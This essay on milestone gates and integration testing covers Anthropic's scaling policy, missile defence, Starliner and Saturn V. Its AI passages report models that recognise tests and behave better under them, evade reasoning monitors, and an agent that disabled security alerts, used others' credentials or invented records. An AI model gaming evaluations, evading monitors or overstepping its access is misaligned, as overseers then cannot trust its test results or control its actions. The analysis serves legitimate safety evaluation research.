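The way GAO measured cost growth may also explain part of the gap. It measured from an estimate made around the start of development, which left out any money a programme had already spent on maturing its technology. Two programmes could therefore spend the same amount in total and show very different growth. The figures support treating immature technology as a warning that an estimate is too low, but planners cannot use them to work out how much money a gate would save. The figures are even weaker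 as evidence about safety, because a weapon can stay within its budget and still not work.

### Gates for safeguards that do not exist yet

An AI developer that wants a gate has to write it for models it has not built and safeguards that may not have been invented yet. Anthropic made the first attempt in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, a model that reached a certain level of dangerous capability would need a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the company could not put them in place in time, it would pause development and deployment.

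Anthropic described the nearer levels in detail. ASL-3 mainly addresses people with fairly modest resources and expertise who want to use a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and it includes protection against theft of the model's weights. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what they should contain. The policy therefore set checkpoints for more advanced future models without specifying the standard their safeguards had to meet.

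The nearest milestone, ASL-3, seems to have worked. To meet it, Anthropic developed classifiers, which check what users type and what the model writes and block dangerous content. The company activated the safeguards in May 2025, and Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with pushing it to build them. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because the policy made the safeguards a condition of launching more capable models.

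Anthropic mostly complied with its policy, but its October 2024 review of the first year found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and those in one domain had not been designed to provide the safety margin that the policy required. The company judged that the risk was minimal and, among other changes, lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It may have been right that rushed evaluations were worse, but it was judging its own compliance with rules it had written.

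More seriously, Anthropic's tests could no longer show which side of a threshold a model was on. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing them did not by itself show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

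The same thing happened with AI research. Anthropic's policy set a threshold for models that could do everything it would expect of an entry-level remote researcher. Once a model crossed it, the company had to produce an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had mitigated them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, and replaced the policy two weeks later.

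### Version 3.0 and its public goals

In version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and dropped the commitment to pause. It turned several stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry, including RAND's Security Level 4, a security standard intended to stop states from stealing model weights.

Comparing the old policy with the new one in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher threshold. The remaining threshold for AI research, which used to come after it, is a model able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic no longer commits to making an affirmative case, though it recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" about safety at that point.

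In place of the commitments it dropped, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models, and to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it publicly grades its own progress. Some of these goals resemble milestone tests, since they have a date and a fairly clear definition of success. However, Anthropic may continue building more powerful models if it misses one, so the goals are not gates.

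Anthropic keeps a dated log of the results. By 19 October 2026 the main ones were as follows.

| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| Launch ambitious "moonshot" security projects | Met in April |
| Report on how keeping more data could improve safeguards | Met in March; Anthropic then decided not to set a follow-up goal |
| Prototype an extremely secure research environment | Postponed from May to September, then "broadly achieved", without matching physical security |
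| Prototype a check that outputs come from the right model weights | Met |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | Met by July, in Anthropic's view |
| Build automated red-teaming that outdoes the public bug bounty | Met before the January 2027 deadline |
| Uphold Claude's constitution, the document describing how its models should behave | Partly carried out, then retired |

The log records no missed goals. A broad upgrade of Anthropic's security is due in July 2027. Two other goals are due in January 2027: a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help, and comprehensive monitoring of the company's own AI development. Two policy proposals are also due, one in December 2026 and one in January 2027.

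The red-teaming goal came closest to a proper milestone test. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic had been paying outsiders to break the classifiers that guard against biological weapons, and it tested its automated system on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounty programmes had run for weeks or months. Anthropic judged the results itself, and the test covered only one kind of safeguard, but outsiders can at least see what would have counted as failure.

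The goal on the constitution went less well. Anthropic kept the document public and up to date, and its assessments relied in important part on methods for examining a model's internal workings. But it tested its arguments for alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Dropping the check is reasonable if it was redundant, but it may have found nothing new because it was too weak. Anthropic does not report planting faults in the data to test the check.

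Alignment is now the only one of the Roadmap's four areas without its own dated goal. Anthropic says it is reconsidering which goals would be most effective. But in the Roadmap it still expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits by the time its AI can automate the work of top research teams. It considers that level of automation plausible as soon as early 2027.

### Whether Anthropic should have kept the pause

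Anthropic's main argument for the change is that one company cannot make AI safe by pausing on its own. If it paused while its competitors continued, less careful developers might take the lead, and it would lose much of its ability to do safety research. Some of the safeguards it would have needed may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND calls the highest security standard, Level 5, "currently not possible".

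The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could force a very expensive upgrade or a pause. The pause was never as firm as many people believed. From the second version onwards, a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they would rather Anthropic be honest about its limits than keep a commitment it would not follow. Their point holds for gates in general. If governments or the public expect a company to stop, they may take fewer precautions of their own, and a gate the company would waive then leaves them worse off than no gate.

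They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and keeping it would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously. They doubt a Risk Report would cause the same reaction, even if Anthropic used it to announce that it was going ahead despite an unacceptably high risk. They also worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding anything in return.

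The blogger thezvi is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calling the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and saying that everything depends on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time. By October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin had included the policy change in a list of actions that made him question what kind of company Anthropic was. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a long reply defending the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argued that Anthropic can do much more to raise the industry's standards if it stays at the frontier, and listed safety decisions that had cost it money, such as holding back its Mythos models for several months.

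Competition is a serious reason for Anthropic not to promise an unconditional pause, but it does not explain why the company should grade its own goals or why missing one should have no fixed consequence. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding commitments, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals or board approval before deploying a model above a certain capability level, and neither of these would require Anthropic to fall behind.

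Anthropic also removed a threshold at an awkward time, two weeks after saying it was becoming harder to be confident that its models had not crossed it. The company may have had good reasons, and a rewrite this large must have taken longer than two weeks. But a pass mark fixed in advance is most useful at this stage, when the result is close and a failure would be expensive.

The remaining threshold came into question within nine months. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic's AI seemed to have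 already crossed the threshold.

METR's range for the speed-up was about 1.3 to 3, and it used a later baseline than the policy does, so the answer is again unclear. If Cotra is right, version 3.0 commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals on its Roadmap, where the alignment goal no longer has a date.

### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic's rivals had not solved the problem either. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, for version 2.2 of its policy, in force before the rewrite.

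One group of criteria covered assurance, meaning positive evidence that a model is safe, which is needed when security and protection against misuse are not enough. It matters most when the danger is losing control of the model itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind shared the highest score, 25 per cent, for their plans to develop assurance as AI becomes more capable. On the raters' scale, that score means a company has begun to think about the matter but has given few details. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero on specifying how much assurance would be enough. It was unclear whether the three leading companies had to have assurance in place before their models came close to a critical capability.

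The ratings cover what companies promise in these documents, so a company with good private plans could score badly. But outsiders cannot hold a company to a pass mark it has not published.

METR has examined Anthropic's evidence in more detail. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and mainly objected that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the alignment assessment. The fuller version of the review (METR, 2026) mentions minor misbehaviour that the assessment missed. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research.

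In its second Risk Report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, notes that the company also disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had become saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

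In October, METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

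Anthropic may therefore have reached the right answer with a test that a dangerous model could also have passed. The reviewers' main reason for agreeing will weaken as the models improve, whereas a proven safeguard might have kept working.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but an independent judge should not need permission to publish from the company under review. Anthropic has since promised to embed outside evaluators and give them deeper access.

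The Risk Reports have still given critics more to work with than a simple promise to pause would have. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi picks out several matters from the August edition, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that included training directly on misaligned behaviour. Outsiders would have struggled to find either on their own.

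### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a storm barrier, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. If it can detect the test, it may do what it predicts the testers want, which could differ from what it does in ordinary use.

A pass can show much less if a faulty AI model can recognise the test. Suppose sound models pass a test 95 per cent of the time and faulty ones pass 30 per cent of the time. If a faulty model recognises the test half the time, and then passes as often as a sound one, its overall pass rate rises to 62.5 per cent. A pass then raises confidence that the model is sound from 0.5 to only 0.60. If a faulty model recognises the test every time, a pass does not raise confidence at all.

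Models appear to be recognising tests more often. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra reported that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi argues that similar scores are a bad sign here, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. If models behave better when they recognise a test, then similar scores from a model that recognises more tests would suggest that its underlying behaviour is worse.

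Models do not always behave in real use as they do in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is trying to measure. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. The models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use.

A test whose scores are too high or too low by an unknown amount can still help a developer choose the safer of two models, but it cannot settle whether a model is safe enough to pass a gate. The developer can measure the error by comparing test results with the model's behaviour in real use, but a gate is supposed to come before release.

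OpenAI has several partial solutions. It monitors models during internal use, where it found an agent that had disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering them. OpenAI also has new models continue real past conversations while another model simulates the responses of any software tools. These tasks are more realistic, although a mistake in the simulation can reveal that the situation is artificial.

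Neither method finds rare failures well, and some failures would be too harmful to allow even once in real use. To find these failures, OpenAI gives other AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. When the agents find nothing, the developer still needs to know how often they would have caught a model that was hiding something. Researchers can estimate this by testing the agents on deliberately misaligned models, as long as those models recognise tests at least as well as the model awaiting release.

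## Joining the parts, and building before they are proven

A component can pass all its milestone tests and still fail when it has to work with the others. Suppose all four components of the port city's storm-surge programme have passed. The forecasting program predicts each surge an hour ahead, as its specification requires. The barrier inflates every time but takes 70 minutes, so the surge reaches the harbour ten minutes before the barrier is closed.

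Other faults come from what one component passes to the next. The sensors might report the water's height above the seabed while the forecasting program treats it as height above the quay. Components can also disrupt each other when they share a resource. If the barrier's pumps and the radio link use the same power supply, the link may cut out whenever the pumps start.

Finding these faults takes an integration test, which runs components together, no matter how thoroughly each one has been tested alone. The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of components. Four components form 6 pairs, while 20 form 190. The components in most pairs may never affect each other, but engineers do not always know which ones will.

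The city could prove each component and then join them, or join them early and test the whole. Proving them separately removes many faults cheaply and makes later failures easier to trace, but faults in the connections appear last, after every team has settled its design. Joining them early would reveal the missing ten minutes while the forecasters could still aim for a longer warning. But if the joined system fails, the cause could be in any of the four unproven components or in the connections between them, and one bad component can make the whole system fail even if the other three work.

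Teams can get some of the benefit of both by joining cheap stand-ins for the parts. A simulated barrier that took 70 minutes to close would have exposed the city's problem before anyone built the real one. But the stand-in has to match the real component in whatever respect causes the problem. The engineers on Ariane 5 lost their chance to find its fault when they replaced the real reference units with software models in tests.

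### Starliner's missing test

In December 2019 Boeing launched Starliner, a capsule for taking astronauts to the International Space Station, on its first orbital flight, without a crew. The capsule set its clock from its Atlas V rocket. According to NASA, a coding error made it do so before the rocket had set the correct time in the last part of the countdown. SpaceNews' *Starliner in orbit* puts the error at 11 hours. After leaving the rocket, the capsule failed to fire its thrusters to put itself on course for the station. Boeing had to cancel the docking and bring it home after two days.

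To test the connection between rocket and capsule, Boeing had sent the capsule's electronics, loaded with the flight software, to the rocket's manufacturer in Denver for a simulated launch. But the engineers ended the simulation when the capsule separated from the rocket. John Mulholland, who managed the programme for Boeing, said the engineers would have seen the missed burn if they had run the simulation until the burn was due, according to Aerospace America's *Complete findings from NASA-Boeing review coming next week*.

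The team had chosen to simulate the mission in pieces, and Mulholland denied that this was a deliberate shortcut. Short simulations are easier to repeat and to diagnose. But each one has to start from an assumed state, and a simulation that begins after separation will normally have the clock set correctly. To catch an error that begins in one phase and causes damage in the next, engineers have to carry the results of the first phase into the second.

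While the capsule was in orbit, engineers searched the rest of its software and found another error. It might have caused the service module to fire the wrong thrusters and hit the capsule after the two separated for the return to Earth. Boeing corrected the error in time. Paul Hill, a member of NASA's safety panel, said it had the "potential for catastrophic spacecraft failure", according to Aviation Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software*.

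The investigators eventually made 80 recommendations. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) lists 21 on testing and simulation, including an end-to-end test before every flight, which Boeing had not run before this one. Boeing also agreed to repeat the flight at its own expense (AVweb, *NASA Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Review*), which surely cost more than a few more hours of simulation would have.

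An end-to-end software test would still have missed the problem with Starliner's thrusters, its other serious weakness, because the simulated thrusters would always have worked. According to The Space Review's account of a later NASA report, tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than the limits they were qualified for, and NASA accepted the risk. Thrusters failed on both uncrewed flights. On the first flight with astronauts, in 2024, so many failed that the capsule could not dock until the crew and controllers had recovered some of them.

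### Apollo's all-up flight

In 1963 NASA planned to test the Saturn V, the rocket for its Moon landings, in steps. The first flight would have a live first stage and inert upper stages, the next would have two live stages, and so on. George Mueller, who had just taken charge of human spaceflight at NASA, cancelled this plan on 1 November. He ordered the first flight to have three live stages and a complete spacecraft. He knew this approach from Air Force missiles and called it "all-up" testing.

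Mueller had concluded that NASA could not otherwise reach the Moon by the end of the decade, and Congress was pressing for budget cuts. According to NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023), the older method would have required four separate flights, an extra 12 months of preparation and hundreds of millions of dollars. Under Mueller's schedule, astronauts could fly on the third Saturn V instead of the seventh.

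The order shocked the engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, who were building the rocket under Wernher von Braun. In Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, von Braun recalled that they had learned the hard way not to make more than one major change between test flights. One of his staff asked how anyone could even estimate the chance that a new first stage would work on its first flight. Von Braun eventually supported Mueller, but he wanted NASA to keep a fallback in case a serious problem arose before launch.

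A simple count supports Mueller's case for all-up testing. Suppose each of the three stages has at most one hidden fault, which a failed flight reveals and engineers then repair. Testing in steps takes three flights and all-up testing takes one, plus a repeat in either case for each faulty stage. All-up testing therefore saves two flights, and two first stages, however many stages are faulty. Its disadvantage is that the programme loses a live third stage and a spacecraft whenever a lower stage fails, which can happen at most twice.

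The count depends on engineers being able to tell what went wrong, which is harder when more of the rocket is new. NASA reduced this problem through thorough ground testing. Each of the first stage's five engines had to run for about 150 seconds in flight, and engineers fired each one for an average of 650 seconds beforehand. The third stage was also essentially the same as one already flown on the smaller Saturn IB rocket.

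Joining the parts on the ground then revealed many more faults. In March 1967 managers had a list of 1,200 problems, which their teams planned to clear at 80 a day. In June they took the assembled rocket apart because of flawed welds in the second stage. A rehearsal of the countdown took three weeks instead of one. Valves in the first stage opened together when they should have opened in sequence, and filling the second stage's oxygen tanks too quickly damaged equipment inside it. The long delays created new faults, as components with short lifetimes began to wear out. Arthur Rudolph, who managed the Saturn V programme, said none of this surprised him, because so many components had never worked together.

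The rocket flew on 9 November 1967, and almost everything worked. Von Braun then admitted to Rudolph that he had not thought such a flight possible on the first try.

The second flight, on 4 April 1968, went badly. About two minutes after launch the rocket began to shake lengthwise, which engineers call "pogo". The engines had a natural vibration of about 5.5 cycles per second. As the tanks emptied, the rocket's own vibration rose to nearly the same frequency, and the two reinforced each other. Later a fuel line broke in one of the second stage's five engines. The control system tried to shut that engine down, but the signal to close its oxygen valve went to a different engine, which stopped as well. The third stage, whose engine had the same kind of fuel line, then failed to restart in orbit.

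The fuel line had passed its ground tests because the liquid hydrogen inside it was so cold that it liquefied the surrounding air, which collected around the line's flexible sections and damped their vibration. There is no air in space to do this. When engineers repeated the test with eight lines in a vacuum chamber, all eight broke within 100 seconds. The misdirected signal came from a bad connection that would probably have stayed hidden for as long as all five engines shut down together.

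People disagreed about how close the flight came to disaster. Von Braun said a crew would have returned safely. Lambright (1998), in *Case Studies in NASA High-Technology Risk Assessment and Management*, wrote that the astronauts would have had to abort the flight, if they had survived the shaking.

The main drawback of all-up testing was having fewer flights before the first crew. Suppose a first-stage fault causes trouble on half of all flights. The chance of seeing no trouble is one in four over two flights, but only one in 64 over six. The pogo vibration was present on the first flight, but too weak to cause alarm. NASA made up for having fewer flights with more work on the ground. By August engineers had redesigned the fuel line, fitted helium-filled shock absorbers to the first stage's oxygen lines and test-fired both stages successfully.

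In December 1968 the third Saturn V took three astronauts around the Moon. NASA had made that mission depend on the success of a crewed flight in Earth orbit in October. According to Lambright, Mueller himself was at first sceptical about going so far so soon. He had been willing to risk a rocket to save time, but he was more reluctant to risk a crew.

### Fielding before testing: Ground-based Midcourse Defense

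The early Saturn V flights were tests, and nobody's safety depended on them. With concurrency, people may also have to rely on the system before the tests are finished. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012) defines concurrency broadly as "the overlap between technology development and product development or between product development and production".

Programmes build unproven parts to meet an urgent need, to deliver sooner, to avoid fielding obsolete technology or to keep an experienced workforce together. GAO accepts this to a limited extent. For example, it thinks a programme can reasonably order materials that take a long time to arrive before deciding on production, if engineers have finished most of the development testing and confirmed that the design works.

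The United States went much further with its Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system, which has interceptors in silos in Alaska and California. If North Korea launched a missile at an American city, satellites would detect the launch, and radars would track the warhead and try to distinguish it from decoys and debris. A booster would then carry a "kill vehicle" into space, where it would steer itself into the warhead at a closing speed of up to 10 kilometres per second.

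In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin fielding missile defences in 2004. The country had no other defence against long-range missiles, and an interceptor with a modest chance of hitting one was better than none. Early production can also provide information that a prototype cannot. The head of the Missile Defense Agency later defended early purchases of another interceptor partly on the grounds that they tested the manufacturing process and helped to show how reliable the interceptor was and what it would cost.

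*Missile Defense*, GAO's 2004 report, found that as the deadline approached, nobody had tested GMD in unscripted, realistic conditions. GAO expected the first system's effectiveness to be "largely unproven" and recommended independent, realistic tests of each version. The Pentagon answered that the rules did not require formal operational testing before full-rate production.

The agency met its deadline with a few interceptors of a version called CE-I. One of them hit a target in 2006, in a flight intended only to collect data, but the Pentagon's testing office reported that the hit would not have destroyed a real warhead. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020) gives the results of the proper intercept tests from 2007 to 2019. These tests exclude that flight and another in which the target failed.

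| Kill vehicle | Intercept tests | Hits | Interceptors deployed by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE-I | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| CE-II | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| CE-II Block I | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| All versions | 8 | 5 | 44 |

Five hits in eight tests is weak evidence about how often the system would work. If all eight tests had used the same interceptor in the same conditions, a true success rate anywhere between about 25 and 90 per cent could plausibly have produced that result. But there were three versions, and the two most numerous had the worse records.

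The most demanding test took place in March 2019. The target represented an intercontinental missile with countermeasures, and the agency fired two interceptors at it, as operators would in a real attack. The first destroyed the warhead and the second hit one of the remaining objects, as intended. By 2020 the agency had not tested an interception at night or against several missiles at once. It had averaged less than one GMD flight test a year, although early plans had called for up to four.

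### The cost of the second version

The agency committed to the CE-II in 2004, before it had shown that the first version worked. The upgrade was partly meant to replace obsolete parts, but the new parts also changed how the interceptor performed. The first two CE-II tests, in January and December 2010, both failed. By then the contractors had delivered 12 interceptors, including the two that the agency used in those tests.

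Investigators found that the design did not work as intended. A programme official expected refits to cost about $18 million for each of the ten remaining interceptors, or $180 million in all. The agency had planned to have the CE-II ready in 2009, but now could not decide before 2013 whether to declare it operational.

GAO also points out that the cost of flight tests to confirm the CE-II's abilities rose from $236 million to about $1 billion. Most of this increase is weak evidence against concurrency, because a faulty design would have needed investigation and new tests even if production had started later. The overlap's main effects were therefore the refits and the halt in production.

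Overlap also makes a programme harder to stop. Once a factory is running, a failed test threatens jobs and suppliers as well as the design. During the halt, the agency brought forward refits of five older interceptors to keep the production line busy. GAO wanted the Pentagon to report the cause of a failed test of another interceptor, the SM-3 Block IB, before buying more, but the Pentagon would not agree to delay purchases until it had done so.

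A more expensive mistake also involved the SM-3 family. Experts warned in 2010 that some parts of a later version, the SM-3 Block IIA, might not perform as required. In 2015 the agency waived the requirements because a late redesign would have taken too much time and money. It had meanwhile chosen some of the same parts for GMD's next kill vehicle because they seemed mature and cheap. The kill vehicle programme rated the problem as highly likely and serious in November 2015, but continued until the Pentagon cancelled it in August 2019.

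The cancellation left GMD with few spare interceptors, which limited how often the agency could test the ones it had. The agency is now developing a Next Generation Interceptor, which was delayed 18 months by motor problems, as Novelly reported in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (2026).

### When overlap pays

Planners can compare what early fielding gains if the component works with what it costs if it doesn't. Let p be the chance that the design works and V the value of the extra protection from having it early. Let R be the cost of refits and disrupted production if the design is faulty, and L the harm that follows if people rely on it anyway. Overlap is worthwhile if

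pV > (1 − p)(R + L).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile strike would do $500 billion of damage and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. Perfect protection for four years would be worth $2 billion. If a new interceptor has a 0.5 chance of working, and refits would cost $180 million if it doesn't, fielding it early is an easy choice, because the expected gain is $1 billion and the expected loss is $90 million.

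The answer changes if leaders trust the interceptor and take more risks in a crisis. Suppose this doubles the chance of a strike to 2 in 1,000 a year. The extra risk costs $2 billion over the four years if the interceptor is faulty, which raises the total expected loss to $1.09 billion and makes fielding it early slightly worse than waiting. The refits hardly affect the result, which depends on whether anyone treats an untested defence as a reason to be less cautious.

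This makes the first few GMD interceptors easier to justify than the rush to build the CE-II. The first interceptors gave the country some chance of stopping a missile when it previously had no chance, and building only a few limited the loss if they failed. The CE-II added to an existing defence, so having it early mattered less, yet the agency built a dozen before any test had succeeded. But even the case for the first batch depends on officials having understood how little had been proven. GAO found that the agency had not explained the assumptions behind its performance goals, including the number and type of decoys an enemy would use.

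The calculation also assumes that overlap leads to earlier delivery, but often it doesn't. In December 2006 the agency ordered the first two batteries of THAAD, a defence against shorter-range missiles, before the design was stable. The first battery was ready more than two years late, and production problems added $40 million to the cost. THAAD did eventually work, and hit two targets almost simultaneously in October 2011. The overlap may have saved some time compared with waiting for a stable design, but much less than planners expected.

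Overlap therefore works best when the danger already exists and the remaining doubts concern parts that engineers can replace cheaply. The programme should buy in small batches, make each new batch depend on test results, and make sure the tests are carried out. From 2010 to 2019 the Missile Defense Agency conducted only 37 per cent of its flight tests as it had originally planned for each year, according to GAO. If production stays on schedule while testing falls behind, the two will overlap more than planned.

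### Golden Dome in late 2026

General Guetlein plans to build Golden Dome in two stages. The first, due by 2028, would connect existing systems to defend against an attack by a "rogue" state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The second would add newer technology by 2035, according to Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Guetlein told senators that the fastest way to a credible defence is to upgrade and connect what the military already has, as El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reported.

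The programme's first two large tests concentrated on command software and the links that pass data from sensors to weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said the aim was to find out where the system fails, and that larger tests would follow over the next year. Early integration is sensible here because most of the first stage's components already exist.

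Good connections cannot make up for weak components, however. Better tracking data would not repair a faulty kill vehicle in GMD, one of the existing systems for defending against intercontinental missiles. The timetable is also tight. Pentagon officials want to field an early version of Golden Dome by the end of 2027, according to Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026). In October a senior officer in the task force preparing to operate it said that "there's a lot we still have to figure out".

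The orbital interceptors are on a separate and more careful schedule. The details come mainly from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, because the Space Force will not publish them. The companies must pass a ground test in 2026 and fly their interceptors to a target area in space in 2027 and 2028, before an interception test in 2029 and the first purchases in 2030. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sets funds and dates for secret Golden Dome space programme* adds that companies win a prize at each milestone, and that after the first flight test the Space Force may keep only three of the five teams building one type of interceptor.

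On paper, this avoids the CE-II's main fault, because large purchases come after an interception, not before. Poor performance in the competition also appears to have consequences. In August Guetlein announced that all twelve companies had passed the first milestone, which involved ground tests of components. By December the Pentagon had dropped five of them from parts of the contest. SpaceX and two others lost their places in the competition for the interceptors' control software after performing poorly in the first stage, according to The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, which cites Bloomberg.

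But the plan allows very little time between the interception test and the first purchases. GMD's tests kept revealing faults long after the first interceptors were in their silos, and by 2012 every flight test had led to a change in the interceptor's hardware or software. If the orbital interceptors are similar, a hit in 2029 will lead to repairs, and companies will need time to make them and test again. Buying a small batch in 2030 for further tests would be reasonable, but starting to buy a full constellation then would be much riskier.

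The prizes could make this worse. The first team to complete the 2027 flight test will win a $40 million bonus on top of $126 million. Rewarding speed does little harm in a flight test, where a failure destroys only hardware, but it gives companies a reason to skip the slow ground work that made Apollo's all-up flight a reasonable risk.

It is also unclear when the interceptors will join the rest of the system. The 2029 test should use the actual command software, with sensors that detect the launch and pass on the missile's path, and operators who do not know exactly when the target will fly. If engineers give the interceptor its target's path in advance, they will have tested only the interceptor, and its links to the rest of the system will still be unproven when buying starts.

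Outsiders will have difficulty checking any of this. The Pentagon has not published the system's design or the pass marks for the interceptors, and it has refused to brief the Congressional Budget Office, which wanted the information for its cost estimates.

Funding problems and competition with China could both disrupt the sequence. Most of the programme's 2027 funding depends on a budget bill that Congress may not pass, and the larger integration tests cannot go ahead without that money. China's attempted interception from orbit in October has alarmed US officials, according to The Korea Times, and this strengthens the argument for moving faster. If a lack of money delays flight tests while the 2030 purchase date stays fixed, the Space Force will have to either miss the date or buy interceptors that have never hit a target.

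## Why failures come late, and what makes them harmless or disastrous

The Space Force will have spent years and billions of dollars on its orbital interceptor programme by the time it tests an interceptor against a missile in 2029, so a failure would be very hard to accept. Programmes often end up in this position without anyone choosing it.

The port city's cheapest order of tests has the same effect, because it leaves the expensive barrier test until last. If the other three components pass, a progress report will show three of the four finished, yet the programme will still have a one in two chance of failing at the barrier test. Managers may also do the easy parts first for a worse reason, which is to please funders with early successes.

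Hard tests tend to be postponed. A realistic test needs special equipment, and its designers may have to start again when the component changes. Postponing it also causes little immediate trouble. Forecasters complain when the sensors are late because they need the data, but the other teams can carry on as before without the barrier's storm test, so a manager who is short of money will be tempted to take it from the test.

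Meanwhile the city becomes more committed to the barrier. Suppose the barrier costs $100 million and will be worth $150 million if it works. Before spending anything, the city should go ahead only if the chance of success is above two in three (100 ÷ 150). Once it has spent $90 million, finishing costs only $10 million more and is justified by any chance above about 7 per cent (10 ÷ 150). A test result that would have ended the project at the start may not end it now, even if the planners rightly ignore the money already spent. Officials who have promised the public a barrier will be even more eager to continue.

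This reasoning applies to finishing the barrier, but trusting it is a different matter. Suppose that relying on a faulty barrier would cost the city another $300 million. If p is the chance that the barrier works, finishing it and relying on it is worthwhile only if

150p > 300(1 − p) + 10,

which means that p must be above 69 per cent. The city could therefore be right to finish a barrier with a 50 per cent chance of working, and wrong to let anyone build houses behind it.

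Delays in earlier stages also shorten the last test. If three stages each run two months late and the opening date stays fixed, a twelve-month storm test shrinks to six months and may miss the winter. If the barrier then does badly, there is no time to repair it, and somebody will propose waiving the requirement that it pass the test, much as the Missile Defense Agency waived requirements for parts of the SM-3 Block IIA.

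### When a late failure does harm

A late failure can be anything from embarrassing to disastrous, depending on whether anyone notices the fault in time, whether people have begun to rely on the component, and whether they can still undo what they have done.

If nobody relies on the barrier yet, its failure wastes money and time but leaves the city no less safe than before, even if the barrier is beyond repair. Once people have built houses behind it, the other two questions matter.

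| Once people rely on the barrier | The city notices the fault before a surge | The city does not notice |
|---|---|---|
| It could repair the barrier or move people out in time | Expensive but harmless | Disaster, because nobody knows that they need to act |
| It could do neither | Disaster, though a warning may reduce the harm | Disaster without warning |

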